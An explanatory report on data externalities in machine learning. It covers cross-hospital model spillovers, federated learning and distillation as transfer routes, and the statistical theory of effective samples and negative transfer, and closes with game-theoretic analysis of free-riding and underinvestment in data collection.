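# Data externalities in machine learning: when one party's training data improves another's models

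## What a data externality is

A data externality is an effect that one party's data has on another party and that no price between them accounts for. In economics, an externality is any cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision that caused it. The usual example of a cost is factory smoke, and the usual example of a benefit is bees pollinating the orchard next door. If the orchard's owner agrees to pay for the pollination, it is no longer an externality. In machine learning, the benefit is usually accuracy. Records that one firm, hospital or laboratory collects improve the predictions of another party's model, and that party may be a direct rival.

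Two Boston hospitals provide a small-scale example. Massachusetts General Hospital and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center both treat congestive heart failure, and both keep records that software could use to identify patients who have it. *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records* (Sumsion, Davis and colleagues, 2025) used 1,400 clinical notes from each hospital, and five annotators marked every note yes or no for the condition. These labeled notes are the training data. The task is to decide whether a patient has heart failure from a note and the patient's diagnosis codes and prescriptions. The model is the rule that a computer fits to the training data to do the task on new notes. The best model was a simple weighted count of phrases, codes and drugs, in which "congestive heart failure" raises the score and "CHF father", a sign of family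 history, lowers it.

The team also trained a model on one hospital's notes alone and tested it on the other's. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a model ranks a random positive note above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model trained only on Beth Israel notes scored 0.968 at Mass General, matching the model trained on both hospitals' notes. A model trained only on Mass General notes scored 0.927 at Beth Israel.

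One research team held both sets of notes, so neither hospital was free-riding on the other. If the hospitals had worked separately, and Beth Israel had paid its annotators and then released its model, Mass General could have used that model without annotating its own 1,400 notes. The improvement in Mass General's predictions would be a *spillover*, an improvement in one party's model that comes from another party's data or trained model. If Mass General paid nothing for the improvement, it would also be a data externality.

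A spillover tends to help less when the receiving party already has a lot of data. The *learning curve* is the relation between the amount of training data and a model's accuracy. In *The Shape of Learning Curves*, Viering and Loog (2021) found that it often follows a power law or an exponential, with big gains early and small ones later. They also collected cases where more data made a model worse, and concluded that no single formula fits all curves. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) traced such curves for intensive-care patients at three US health systems, predicting twelve outcomes such as death or the need for a ventilator. When a hospital had few records of its own, a model trained at the other two systems usually beat the local one. The local model caught up after roughly 3,000 local examples. When each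 system used its full records, *pooling* (training on several parties' data together) raised the average AUROC only from 0.810 to 0.816.

Adding data from a different source can also reduce accuracy on one's own task, which is called *negative transfer*. In the same study, after pooling, a standard tree-based model's score fell from 0.787 to 0.784 in Chicago and from 0.800 to 0.797 at Beth Israel, but both differences are well within the margin of error.

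Whether another party's data helps or harms a model depends largely on how similar the two parties' prediction tasks are. *Task correlation*, written ρ, is how well the right answer to one party's task predicts the right answer to the other's. It runs from 0 (not at all) to 1 or −1 (perfectly; at −1 the answers are always opposite, which is just as informative). Predicting heart failure at two hospitals in the same city presumably has a ρ near 1. The *effective samples* in another party's data are the number of extra data points of its own that a party would need to get the same improvement. If a thousand Beth Israel notes improved Mass General's model as much as 600 more of its own would have, they would count as 600 effective samples. The number of effective samples per note depends heavily on ρ.

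### Nonrival, but easy to lock up

Data externalities are possible because data is *nonrival*, meaning any number of parties can use it at once without using it up. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2018) contrasts a kilogram of rice, which can feed only one household, with a million labelled images that every firm in the world could use to train a model.

Economists' usual examples of nonrival goods are public goods such as street lighting, which is not *excludable*, meaning its owner cannot easily stop others from using it. Data is mostly excludable. Jones and Tonetti contrast data with ideas, which are also nonrival but spread as engineers change jobs. They observe that the idea of machine learning is public, while the driving data each carmaker uses for it stays private and can be encrypted. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*,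 call data only partially excludable, since copies are easy to make once someone has access. They add that heavy use can spoil data in practice. For example, a test set that has leaked into training data no longer reliably measures a model's performance.

When data leaks to others, its collector bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so too little gets collected. If data does not leak, its owner may instead hoard it, excluding users who could be given access at almost no cost. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms hoard data because they fear that a better-informed competitor will displace them.

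### Four routes from one party's data to another's model

The simplest way for one party's data to improve another's models is for the raw data to change hands, as a gift, a sale or a licence. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found that most licences for AI training data are non-exclusive, so the owner can sell access to the same data again. The price in a sale reflects the buyer's benefit, but not necessarily the effects on others, such as the buyer's competitors.

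Parties can also build a joint model through *federated learning*, in which each party keeps its raw data and shares only model updates. In the version that Burkhart and colleagues ran, every health system trained its own copy of the model on its own patients and sent the resulting parameters to a central server, which averaged them and sent the average back as the starting point for the next round. Nearly all the gain came within five to ten rounds, and the final model's AUROC was 0.010 to 0.024 lower than that of a model trained on the pooled records. Each party still benefits from the others' records because, as *Cordial Learning* (2026) puts it in general terms, what one device collects extends the effective training set of all the others.

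A **released or queried model** carries much of the information in its training data, as when Mass General runs Beth Israel's model. A model usually loses some accuracy at a new site, and how much depends on the kind of model. When moved between the three intensive-care systems, Burkhart and colleagues' best model lost 0.025 AUROC, while the tree-based model lost 0.079. The receiving party can also benefit without a copy of the model, through *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. This requires only the ability to send the other model questions. It is the hardest route to block, since a company that sells answers to customers also sells them to any competitor who signs up.

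Finally, both parties may buy from a **common supplier**. Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, offers a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025. The four health systems in the study each tuned it on their own past patients before switching it on. Any data used to build the common starting model therefore benefits every hospital that starts from it. AI laboratories also share suppliers, such as Scale AI, which organises data labelling, and Mercor, which hires experts to write training material. Such a firm can use what it learned on one laboratory's order when it works on another's.

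### Three effects under one name

Writers use "data externality" in three senses. This report mainly covers the first, in which one party's data improves another party's predictions. In the second, a firm loses customers to a better-equipped rival. In the third, shared data reveals facts about people who never shared anything.

The loss of customers is a form of *business stealing*, in which one firm gains by taking customers from another without adding to the total. *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (Tang, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Three firms hold equal amounts of data, and all customers go to whichever firm predicts best, splitting evenly in a tie. Two of the firms pool their data and take half the market each. Then the third joins the pool. Each firm can now train on all three firms' data, so all three predict better than before, but the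 two original partners' shares fall from a half to a third. Customers are better off, but the newcomer's share of the market came entirely from its partners.

Tang and colleagues point out that the two effects tend to occur together. Firms that serve the same customers solve nearly the same prediction problem, so their data is most useful to each other where they have the most to lose from sharing it. Sharing can still benefit them overall. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (2026), which tests a sharing contract on real data, reports the largest benefits where the learning task is hard or the firms start out with similar datasets.

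If people resemble one another, data about one of them is also data about the rest. *The Economics of Social Data* (2020) defines the data externality on a consumer as her surplus when everyone else shares their data and she doesn't, minus her surplus when nobody shares. It is negative if the others' data only helps a seller work out what she would pay, but it can be positive if she learns something about her own tastes from it. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (2026) considers a further harm, in which a firm discloses data about one customer and so changes the prices that a later seller quotes to every similar customer. Consent rules do little about this because, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes, the inference about one person rests on data that a different person validly agreed to share.

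It matters which effect a writer means, because people share too much data when disclosure harms bystanders, while data owners collect and share too little when their data improves other parties' predictions. Both effects come from the same correlation between people or tasks.

### Free-riding, underinvestment and the planner

Suppose another thousand annotated notes would cost Beth Israel $10,000. The improvement in its own care would be worth $8,000 to Beth Israel, and the better model would be worth another $5,000 to Mass General. Beth Israel, deciding alone, does not buy the notes. Economists compare this decision with that of a *planner*, an imagined decision-maker who maximises the parties' combined net benefit. The planner would buy the notes because their total value of $13,000 exceeds their cost. *Underinvestment* means collecting less data than the planner would choose.

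*Free-riding* is collecting less data because another party's data will serve. Once Mass General has Beth Israel's model, it is already on the flat part of its learning curve, and its own notes would add little. One hospital annotating while the other does not may then be an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone, even if the result is bad for everyone.

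Free-riding and underinvestment often occur together, but they are separate. Tong and Manea (2026), in *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries*, model two firms whose machines, such as robots, generate training data as they work. When the firms pool that data, each ignores the benefit its own data gives the other. At fixed prices, they therefore always deploy fewer machines than a social planner would. Whether they deploy fewer than two firms that learn only from their own data depends on the learning curve. If it is still steep at the pooled amount of data, pooling can make each firm deploy more.

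### Descent from the economics of research

Much of this reasoning is older than machine learning. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treated invention as the production of information. Passing information on costs very little, so efficient use requires that it be free, but then nobody has a reason to produce it. Property rights restore that incentive only by restricting use. Arrow therefore expected too little investment in research. He also noticed that useful observations arise as a by-product of ordinary business, as most commercial data does today. Finally, he described a paradox in which buyers cannot tell what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have acquired it without paying. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas think the paradox is sharper for data, because inspecting a dataset can give the buyer a perfect copy.

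In separate work that same year, Arrow set out the theory of learning by doing, in which productivity rises with accumulated experience. Tong and Manea adapt this theory, replacing experience with data from deployed machines. In the same line of work, Spence's *Cost Reduction, Competition, and Industry Performance* (1984) argues that firms have less incentive to pay for knowledge that leaks to competitors.

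d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, gave the leak a number. Two firms each choose an amount of research, *x*, and then compete in the product market. Firm *i* has a unit cost of

*A* − *x*ᵢ − β*x*ⱼ

where *A* is the cost without any research and β, between 0 and 1, is the share of the rival's research that reaches firm *i* without payment. Research by one firm does two things to the other. It lowers the other's costs, in proportion to β, and it makes the first firm a tougher competitor. In their model the net effect on the rival's output is proportional to 2β − 1, so it is a benefit when β is above 0.5 and a harm below. Firms that agree on research budgets jointly, while still competing for customers, take that effect into account. Above 0.5 they do more research than firms deciding separately, and below it they do less. The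 planner does more than either at any β.

The size of such leaks was long hard to measure because knowledge spillovers and business stealing both affect a firm's results, but in opposite directions. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects in data on US firms by using changes in federal and state tax incentives that raised or lowered research spending. Knowledge spillovers were clearly larger, and the gross return to society from research was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for it.

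That result is about research in general and may not apply to data, because the size of the leak has different causes. In a 1990 erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin listed three things that could change β: the nature of the research (generic results leak more than applied ones), the nature of the product, and the contracts between the firms. For data, the four routes play a role similar to contracts, since they govern how much gets through. But a route can pass on only what is useful to the recipient, and that depends first of all on ρ.

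## Statistical theory: when data from one task helps with another

A model simple enough to solve by hand gives the size of a spillover for any task correlation ρ. In this model, two hospitals, A and B, each want to know how much a new drug lowers blood pressure, on average, in their own patients. The true averages differ somewhat because the hospitals treat different people. Each hospital takes readings from its own patients, and the size of the spillover from B to A is the number of effective samples B's readings are worth to A.

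Both hospitals start with the same expected value, and the true value at each varies around it with variance τ² (the average squared distance from the expected value). The two true values have correlation ρ, which both hospitals know. Each reading equals the hospital's true value plus noise of variance σ², and all of these quantities are normally distributed. B has *m* readings.

### Deriving the number of effective samples

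Start with what A learns from its own readings. It helps to work with *precision*, which is one divided by the variance, because precision from independent sources adds up. The starting expectation contributes 1/τ² and each reading contributes 1/σ², so after *n* readings the variance left in A's estimate is

1 / (1/τ² + *n*/σ²)

Now suppose A has only B's readings. Their average equals B's true value plus noise of variance σ²/*m*, so it has a total variance of τ² + σ²/*m*. Its covariance with A's true value, which measures how far the two move together, is ρτ². The standard formula for predicting one normal variable from another then leaves A with a variance of

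τ² − ρ²τ⁴ / (τ² + σ²/*m*)

The effective samples, *n*ₑ, are the number of A's own readings that would leave the same variance. Setting the two expressions equal and solving gives

*n*ₑ = ρ²*m* / (1 + (1 − ρ²)*m*τ²/σ²)

The top of the fraction is a flat discount: B's first few readings are each worth about ρ² of one of A's, or a quarter of a reading at ρ = 0.5. The bottom grows with *m*, so later readings are worth less and less. This happens because A's true value has two parts. One part moves with B's true value, and B's readings can pin it down. The other part, with variance (1 − ρ²)τ², is unrelated to B. However many readings B collects, they are never worth more to A than

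(σ²/τ²) × ρ²/(1 − ρ²)

of A's own. As an illustration, let the true averages vary between hospitals with a standard deviation of 1 mmHg (the usual unit of blood pressure), and let single readings vary with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg. Then σ²/τ² = 100, and B's data has these values to A:

| Task correlation ρ | 100 readings from B | 1,000 readings from B | Unlimited readings from B |
|---|---|---|---|
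| 0.5 | 14 | 29 | 33 |
| 0.9 | 68 | 279 | 426 |
| 0.99 | 96 | 817 | 4,925 |
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | no limit |

The ceiling on the value of B's readings to A rises more than elevenfold as ρ goes from 0.9 to 0.99, so knowing that two hospitals have "nearly the same" task isn't enough to estimate that value. At ρ = 0.5, even a million readings from B would be worth only 33 of A's.

The ceiling also scales with σ²/τ², the ratio of noise to real variation between hospitals. If the standard deviation of the readings fell to about 3 mmHg, every ceiling in the table would fall to a tenth of its value. A few of A's own readings would then be more informative to A than any amount of data from B. Other parties' data helps most when each data point is noisy and the parties differ little.

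### What the formula implies

Only ρ² appears in the formula, so a known negative correlation helps A as much as a positive one of the same size, once A flips the sign. In a two-party election, for example, a poll of one party's vote share also measures the other's.

B's 1,000 readings at ρ = 0.9 are worth 279 of A's own, however many A already has. But the more A has, the less it gains from the extra readings. They cut the variance of A's estimate from 0.50 to 0.21 if A has 100 readings and from 0.091 to 0.073 if it has 1,000. If it has 10,000, the variance falls only from 0.0099 to 0.0096, a reduction few would pay for.

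When a small party and a large one exchange data, the small party therefore gains more, even though ρ is the same in both directions. Suppose A has 100 readings, B has 1,000, and ρ is 0.9. A's data helps B as much as 68 more of B's own readings would, and B's data helps A as much as 279 more of A's own. After a swap, A's variance falls by 58 per cent and B's by 6 per cent. B has little reason to agree unless A offers something else.

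The derivation used only the number of B's readings and their average. The individual records would add nothing, because their scatter around the average contains no information about either hospital's true value. So in this model, B helps A as much by publishing its estimate and sample size as by handing over every record. A needs the sample size to decide how much weight to give the estimate.

Real models compress their training data less neatly. B's model leaves out whatever B had no use for, which may include something A cares about. In Burkhart and colleagues' intensive-care study, for example, federated training did slightly worse than pooling the records, whereas the hospital model would predict no loss.

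### From one number to a whole function

Most prediction tasks involve many unknown numbers. In *Learning curves for multi-task Gaussian process regression*, Ashton and Sollich (2012) derived learning curves for parties that each learn an unknown function, such as how the drug's effect changes with age. A *Gaussian process* learns such a function on the assumption that similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. It represents the function as a sum of components, from broad trends to fine wiggles, each with its own prior variance. When there is only one component and the error is small compared with the noise, their formula reduces to the blood-pressure calculation.

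The same limit holds in the fuller version. When A has no examples of its own, its error can't fall below a fraction 1 − ρ² of its starting value, however many examples the other party has. This minimum is 19 per cent of the starting error at ρ = 0.9 and 75 per cent at ρ = 0.5.

Ashton and Sollich also simulated two tasks, with three quarters of the examples coming from the other task, and drew A's learning curve for several values of ρ². With few examples the curves were evenly spaced, so each increase in ρ² brought a similar improvement. As examples accumulated, every curve with ρ below 1 moved towards the curve for ρ = 0, where the other task's data is ignored. Ashton and Sollich had not expected this result, and they call multi-task learning "asymptotically useless" in this case. The effect was somewhat weaker in the simulations than in their formula.

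Applying the formula for effective samples to one component at a time explains why. A has already learned the broad trends well from its own data, and B's data can add at most a little there. Neither party has enough data to learn the finest wiggles, so B's data helps substantially only with the components in between. A smooth function has few of these, because its prior variance drops very quickly from one component to the next. A rough function has many, and B's data continues to help somewhat however much data A has.

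With many parties, the error floor is lower. Suppose every pair of tasks has the same correlation ρ, as if each function were a shared part plus a private part. A large number of parties can together learn the shared part even if most of them have contributed no data. Ashton and Sollich showed that the error on every task then falls to a plateau of 1 − ρ, compared with 1 − ρ² for a single partner. In their simulation of 200 tasks with ρ² = 0.8, the curve bent at an error of about 0.106, as the formula predicted, whereas a single partner with unlimited data would have left an error of 0.2. The error falls below the plateau only when each party has many examples of its own. In the blood-pressure illustration at ρ = 0.9, unlimited data from very many hospitals would be worth 900 readings to a newcomer, compared with 426 from one hospital.

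### Pooling when nobody knows the correlation

All of this assumes that A knows ρ and discounts B's data accordingly. Often A doesn't know it, and simply mixes the two sets of readings and takes the overall average. Let *d* be the true gap between the two hospitals. A's expected squared error after this naive pooling has two parts:

(*m*/(*n* + *m*))² *d*² + σ²/(*n* + *m*)

The first is squared *bias*, a systematic error that arises because B's readings pull the average towards B's true value. The second is *variance*, the error from noise, and it shrinks as the pool grows. If A uses only its own readings it has no bias, and its error is σ²/*n*. Comparing the two, naive pooling helps exactly when

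*d*² < σ²(1/*n* + 1/*m*)

The right-hand side is the typical squared gap that noise alone would produce between the two hospitals' averages. So pooling helps if the real difference is smaller than the gap noise would typically produce, and otherwise it causes negative transfer.

The same partner can therefore help one hospital and harm another. Suppose B has 1,000 readings and its true value is 0.8 mmHg away from A's. If A has 100 readings, pooling cuts its expected squared error from 1.0 to 0.62. If A has 1,000, pooling raises it from 0.10 to 0.21. Pooling offers less benefit to a hospital that already has plenty of data, and a bad partner can do it much more harm.

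The amount of source data matters too. A hospital with 1,000 readings and the same 0.8 mmHg gap would gain a little by adding up to about 185 of B's readings, and would gain most at 85. Beyond 185, it would do worse than with its own readings alone, and each addition would make the result worse still. If the gap were under about 0.3 mmHg, any amount would help, and if it were over 10 mmHg, even a single reading would hurt.

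In *Analysis of Information Transfer from Heterogeneous Sources via Precise High-dimensional Asymptotics*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that the same three cases arise in linear regression with many input features. Their model learns one set of coefficients for both parties and rescales it for each. Let *D*² be the average squared distance between the two parties' true coefficients, *p* the number of features and *n* the number of target points. Pooling always helps if *D*² is at most σ²*p*/(*n* − *p*), and always hurts if *D*² is at least σ²*n*/(*n* − *p*). Between these limits, it helps only up to a certain amount of source data. With one feature, the limits are almost identical to those for the hospitals.

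Yang and colleagues ran a simulation with 100 features and 300 target points. At a squared distance of 0.08, pooling helped with any amount of source data. At 0.18 and 0.245 it helped only within a limited range of amounts, and at 0.405 it always hurt. Because error can fall and then rise as source data is added, they suggest adding it gradually and stopping when accuracy on the target drops. In 15 trials with text-classification datasets, this cut computation by 65 per cent compared with standard training, with no loss of accuracy.

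*Phase Transitions in Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Perceptrons* (2021) reports a similarly sharp switch in classification, where transfer goes from harmful to helpful as the similarity of the two tasks passes a critical value.

Pooling data from two tasks can do harm when the tasks have different right answers, but noisier data alone does no harm if the pool is weighted properly. *Transfer Learning Across Datasets with Different Input Dimensions* (Silvestrin, van Zanten and colleagues, 2022) studies the case of an organisation with many old records and a few new ones that include an extra measurement, such as one from a newly installed sensor. The same coefficients govern both sets, and the missing measurement acts as additional noise in the old records. If the analyst weights each dataset by one divided by its noise variance, the pooled estimate is unbiased and does at least as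 well as an estimate from the new data alone.

### Testing before pooling

An organisation considering another party's data wants to know in advance whether it will help. Obst and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer Learning for Linear Regression*, defined the *transfer gain* as the target party's prediction error when it trains alone minus its error when it also uses the source data. A negative gain is called negative transfer. The gain depends on the unknown true coefficients, so they derived a statistical test that predicts its sign, and tried it successfully on electricity demand data.

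*When to Transfer* (Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Petetin, 2025) turns the idea into a procedure for deciding how much source data to use, and from which sources. It fits the target and source models separately and uses the fitted coefficients to estimate the gain from adding another chunk of source data. Like the hospital calculation, the formula for this gain splits the pooled error into bias and variance. The procedure subtracts a safety margin from the estimated gain. If the result is positive, it adds the chunk and considers the next one. If several sources are available, it can take the chunk with the highest score. The procedure needs some held-out target data, typically about 50 points.

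In the strict version of the test, the safety margin is large enough to keep the chance of accepting harmful data below a chosen level. For a level of 5 per cent, the margin is about 4.4 standard errors. Cherkaoui and colleagues thought this could be too cautious for small samples and used a margin of only 0.01 standard errors in all their experiments. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the version of the test that produced their good results.

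In simulations with 50 coefficients and up to 10,000 source points, the procedure cut the error substantially when target data was scarce and the tasks were close. When the distance between the two sets of coefficients went above roughly 0.5, it used none of the source data and matched the target-only model. On two real datasets, the gains were small for every method compared, probably because the relationships were not linear. The procedure's main benefit there was avoiding the large losses that naive pooling can cause.

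Why not estimate ρ itself and use the formula for effective samples? One difficulty is that two hospitals with one unknown number each supply a single pair of true values, and nobody can estimate a correlation from one pair. They would need a series of questions that both had answered. Even then the estimate is poor. Hvarfner, Daulton and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls and Remedies for Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization*, give a lower bound on the variance of any such estimate from *N* paired observations:

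(1 − ρ²)² / (*N*(1 + ρ²))

When ρ = 0.5, an estimate of ρ from ten pairs of observations has a standard error of at least 0.21. Reducing it to 0.05 takes at least 180 pairs. If the two parties measured their functions at different inputs, the observations do not pair up exactly and the estimate is less precise.

Bayesian optimization searches for the best settings of a system that is expensive to test, using as few trials as possible and often reusing data from earlier searches. Hvarfner and colleagues simulated a target task and two source tasks, each with a true correlation of 0.8 to the target, and gave the standard multi-task model five target points and four from each source. In one typical run, the model estimated the correlations as +1.00 and −0.95. Over 25 runs, it often got the sign wrong or produced estimates stuck at the extremes. On most of their test functions, it did worse than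 a model that ignored the source data.

In the blood-pressure model, if A has no data of its own, B's data still helps when A overestimates ρ by less than a factor of two. If A overestimates it by more than that, A would do better to ignore B's data, and getting the sign wrong always hurts. With 1,000 readings from B, if A believes ρ is −0.95 when it is actually 0.8, A's error is more than three times that of its starting guess. Hvarfner and colleagues therefore recommend ruling out negative correlations, arguing that nobody would knowingly choose a negatively correlated source. In theory a negative ρ is as informative as a positive one, but this helps little in practice unless the sign is known in advance, as it is in the election example.

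### Source and target data in general

The parties in the hospital model have different right answers, but parties can also share a right answer and see different cases. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, studied classification, where a rule sorts cases into two groups, and assumed that one rule is best for both parties. They relate the source to the target with a *transfer exponent*, *r*. If a rule's error on the source is within ε of the best possible, its error on the target is within about ε^(1/*r*) of the best possible, so *m* source points are worth roughly *m*^(1/*r*) target points. With *r* = 2, for example, 10,000 source points count as about 100. The source data keeps helping without a ceiling, though ever more slowly, because it eventually leads to the right rule.

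Unlike ρ, the transfer exponent can differ by direction. Suppose the right rule is a cutoff on a blood test. A hospital that sees hardly any patients near the cutoff can't locate it precisely, so its data is limited help to a hospital with patients at every level. Data going the other way doesn't have this limitation. If the source's patients cluster around the cutoff, its data can be more useful to the target than the target's own, which Hanneke and Kpotufe call super-transfer. The same can happen when the source has cleaner labels, as a laboratory might compared with a busy clinic.

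They also found, surprisingly, that the target party can do about as well as possible by using only the more informative dataset. "About" here means up to a constant factor, so this is consistent with the hospital model, in which A's own readings and the effective samples from B add up. The larger of the two effective sample sizes is at least half their sum, so discarding the smaller at most roughly doubles the variance. That factor of two is a detail in the theory, but it might matter to a hospital.

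Choosing the better dataset is hard because a comparison on a small held-out sample is noisy and can miss the advantage of a very large source. Hanneke and Kpotufe showed that the target party can avoid this problem by considering only the rules that do nearly as well as possible on the source, then choosing the one that does best on the target. The target party doesn't need to know the transfer exponent.

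Sometimes the two datasets together are much better than either alone, and *Help Me Help You* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2026) characterizes exactly when this happens. The typical case involves a *spurious feature*, which predicts the answer in the source data for the wrong reason. For example, a source collection of photographs might support two rules equally well, one based on the object and one on the background colour. A few target photographs are enough to eliminate the background rule, and the large source collection then helps refine the object rule. In this "strong" regime, a small amount of target data makes a large source dataset much more useful.

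Linear regression never falls in the strong regime. Up to a constant factor, the best guaranteed error with *p* coefficients, *n* target points and *m* source points is the smaller of

*p*σ²/*n*  and  λ*p*σ²/*m* + ε₀

where λ measures how differently the two parties' inputs are spread, and ε₀ is the extra error on the target from using the source's best rule. With unlimited source data the second expression stops at ε₀. The source is then worth about *p*σ²/ε₀ target points, so the ceiling returns as soon as the right answers differ.

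Hanneke and Kpotufe use an extreme example to show how common methods fail. Every case looks the same, the right answer is always yes for the target task and always no for the source task, and there is more source data. Naive pooling gives the wrong answer on the target every time. So does fine-tuning, in the simplified form they analyse, because training on the source first leaves only rules that predict no. Training on target data alone gives the right answer every time. Their own procedure lists the rules that fit the target data acceptably and those that fit the source data acceptably, then picks a rule on both lists. If there is none, it picks the rule on the target list that fits the source data best. Its guaranteed rate of improvement is never worse than that of target data alone. They describe the procedure as mostly theoretical, though it is efficient to compute for linear regression.

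In *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020), Hanneke and Kpotufe consider many datasets of fixed size that all share the same best rule. A learner that knew how each dataset related to the target could keep improving as datasets were added. They proved that without this knowledge no algorithm can guarantee this improvement, except when the labels contain little noise, in which case simply pooling all the data is nearly optimal. A ranking of the datasets from closest to furthest from the target is enough to recover most of the benefit. Reliable information about where each dataset came from can therefore matter as much to a buyer of training data as the amount of data.

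### Pooling unrelated tasks

The formula for effective samples gives zero at ρ = 0, but a well-known result in statistics shows that pooling can help even when tasks are unrelated. Gupta and Kallus (2019), in *Data-Pooling in Stochastic Optimization*, describe the version that Charles Stein proved in 1956. It applies to estimating three or more unknown averages, with independent normal data on each and a known noise variance. The obvious method is to estimate each one by the average of its own data. Stein found a method that uses all the data together and has a lower expected total squared error, whatever the true values are.

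The method works by *shrinkage*, which means pulling each estimate part of the way towards a common anchor value. Gupta and Kallus derive the benefit from bias and variance. Pulling the estimates in adds bias, since the true values are not at the anchor, but it also reduces the effect of noise. Let *v* be the noise variance of each separate average and *S* the mean squared distance of the true values from the anchor. The best amount of shrinkage then lowers the average squared error by

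*v*² / (*v* + *S*)

This is always positive. If *S* equals *v*, the error falls by half, and if *S* is nine times *v*, by a tenth.

Optimal shrinkage is equivalent to giving each task σ²/*S* extra data points located at the anchor. This is the same quantity as the σ²/τ² readings that the starting expectation was worth in the hospital model. The apparent contradiction arises because the hospitals already knew how widely true values vary around the expected one, so data from an unrelated hospital was no use to them. Stein's method has to estimate that variation from the other tasks. Their data doesn't help locate A's true value directly, but the estimated variation is used to decide how far to trust an extreme result.

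Gupta and Kallus extended the idea from estimates to decisions. They simulated 10,000 unrelated stocking problems in which running out costs nine times as much as having a unit left over, with 20 past observations for each product. Pooling the data removed over 80 per cent of the avoidable loss from solving each problem separately. With real sales data from a European chain of drug stores, pooling gave significant benefits when there was a small or moderate amount of data per product.

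The gains become negligible when the true values are far apart, or when each task already has plenty of data, because *v* is then small relative to *S*. For goals other than squared error, pooling may not help at all. Gupta and Kallus give an example in which each task is to guess the more common of two outcomes, the right guess is yes for every task, and the anchor leans towards no. Shrinkage can then turn right guesses into wrong ones but never the reverse.

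The most important limit for separate firms is that Stein's guarantee covers only the total error across all tasks. For a single task, no method beats the plain average for every possible true value. A drug store chain that owns all 10,000 problems can accept worse estimates for a few products because it benefits from the lower total error. If 10,000 separate shops pooled their data in the same way, some could end up with worse estimates than they would have alone, and they could not tell beforehand which ones.

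## Game theory: free-riding and too little data collection

The hospitals in the blood-pressure example had a fixed number of readings. Now let each hospital choose how many to take, and let them serve different towns, so that neither loses patients when the other's estimate improves. Each has full access to the other's readings. Count costs in readings, and suppose that 1 mmHg² of expected squared error costs a hospital as much as 10,000 readings. Hospital A then chooses its number of readings, *n*, to minimise

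1,000,000 / (100 + *n* + *n*ₑ) + *n*

The 100 is there because the starting expectation is worth 100 readings, and *n*ₑ is the number of effective samples in B's readings, given by the formula derived earlier. The fraction is the cost of error, and the last term is the cost of collection. B faces the same problem.

Hospital A keeps taking readings until one more would cut the cost of error by less than one unit, which happens when 100 + *n* + *n*ₑ reaches 1,000. Without sharing, A takes 900 readings. With sharing, it takes 900 minus *n*ₑ, the number of its own readings that B's are worth to it. A planner would also count how much each reading helps the other hospital, and so would take more.

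| Task correlation ρ | Readings each, deciding separately | Readings each, planner | Cost each, deciding separately | Cost each, planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 900 | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| 0.5 | 871 | 873 | 1,871 | 1,871 |
| 0.9 | 662 | 723 | 1,662 | 1,658 |
| 0.99 | 475 | 658 | 1,475 | 1,411 |
| 1 | 450 | 657 | 1,450 | 1,364 |

At ρ = 0.9 each hospital takes 238 fewer readings than it would without sharing. The planner would also cut 177 of these, because the hospitals would otherwise pay twice for much the same information. Only the remaining shortfall of about 60 readings is underinvestment due to free-riding, and it raises each hospital's cost by less than 0.3 per cent.

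The gap between the hospitals and the planner depends on how much B's last reading is worth to A, not on how much all of B's readings are worth together. At ρ = 0.5, B's 871 readings are worth 29 effective samples to A, out of a maximum of 33, and further readings add only about one effective sample per 230. B ignores this benefit when it decides how much to collect, but the benefit is very small. The rate rises to one effective sample per six readings at ρ = 0.9 and one per reading at ρ = 1. An extra reading helps the other hospital about as much as the one that collected it only when the tasks are nearly identical.

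Even with free-riding, sharing leaves both hospitals better off than isolation at every ρ above zero, because neither is hurt when the other's estimate improves and each could ignore the other's data and go back to 900 readings. At ρ = 1, sharing cuts each hospital's cost from 1,900 to 1,450, which is 84 per cent of the planner's saving. All of that saving comes from collecting less data. Each hospital's own readings and the other's add up to the same total as before, so its estimate is as accurate as it was in isolation. The planner would use part of the gain to improve accuracy, cutting the expected squared error from 0.1 to 0.07 mmHg².

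The loss from free-riding grows with the size of the group. With 100 hospitals and ρ = 1, the group still collects only 900 readings, at a cost of 1,009 to each hospital. The planner would have them collect 9,900, which would lower each hospital's cost to 199.

### Who stops collecting

At ρ = 1, any division of the 900 readings between A and B is an equilibrium, so a small difference in cost can determine who collects them. If A's readings cost 10 per cent more than B's, B takes all 900 and A takes none. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, proved this for any number of parties. When everyone receives a model trained on the combined data, only the party with the lowest cost per data point collects any, and it collects as much as it would alone. The other parties collect none because they already have more data than they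 would have collected alone.

They call this "catastrophic free-riding". It means that if a problem is too expensive for any single party to attempt, nobody collects data for it under full sharing either. They also apply the result to a law that makes self-driving car companies pool their data. The law would achieve nothing, because each company would cut its own collection until it had about as much data to train on as before.

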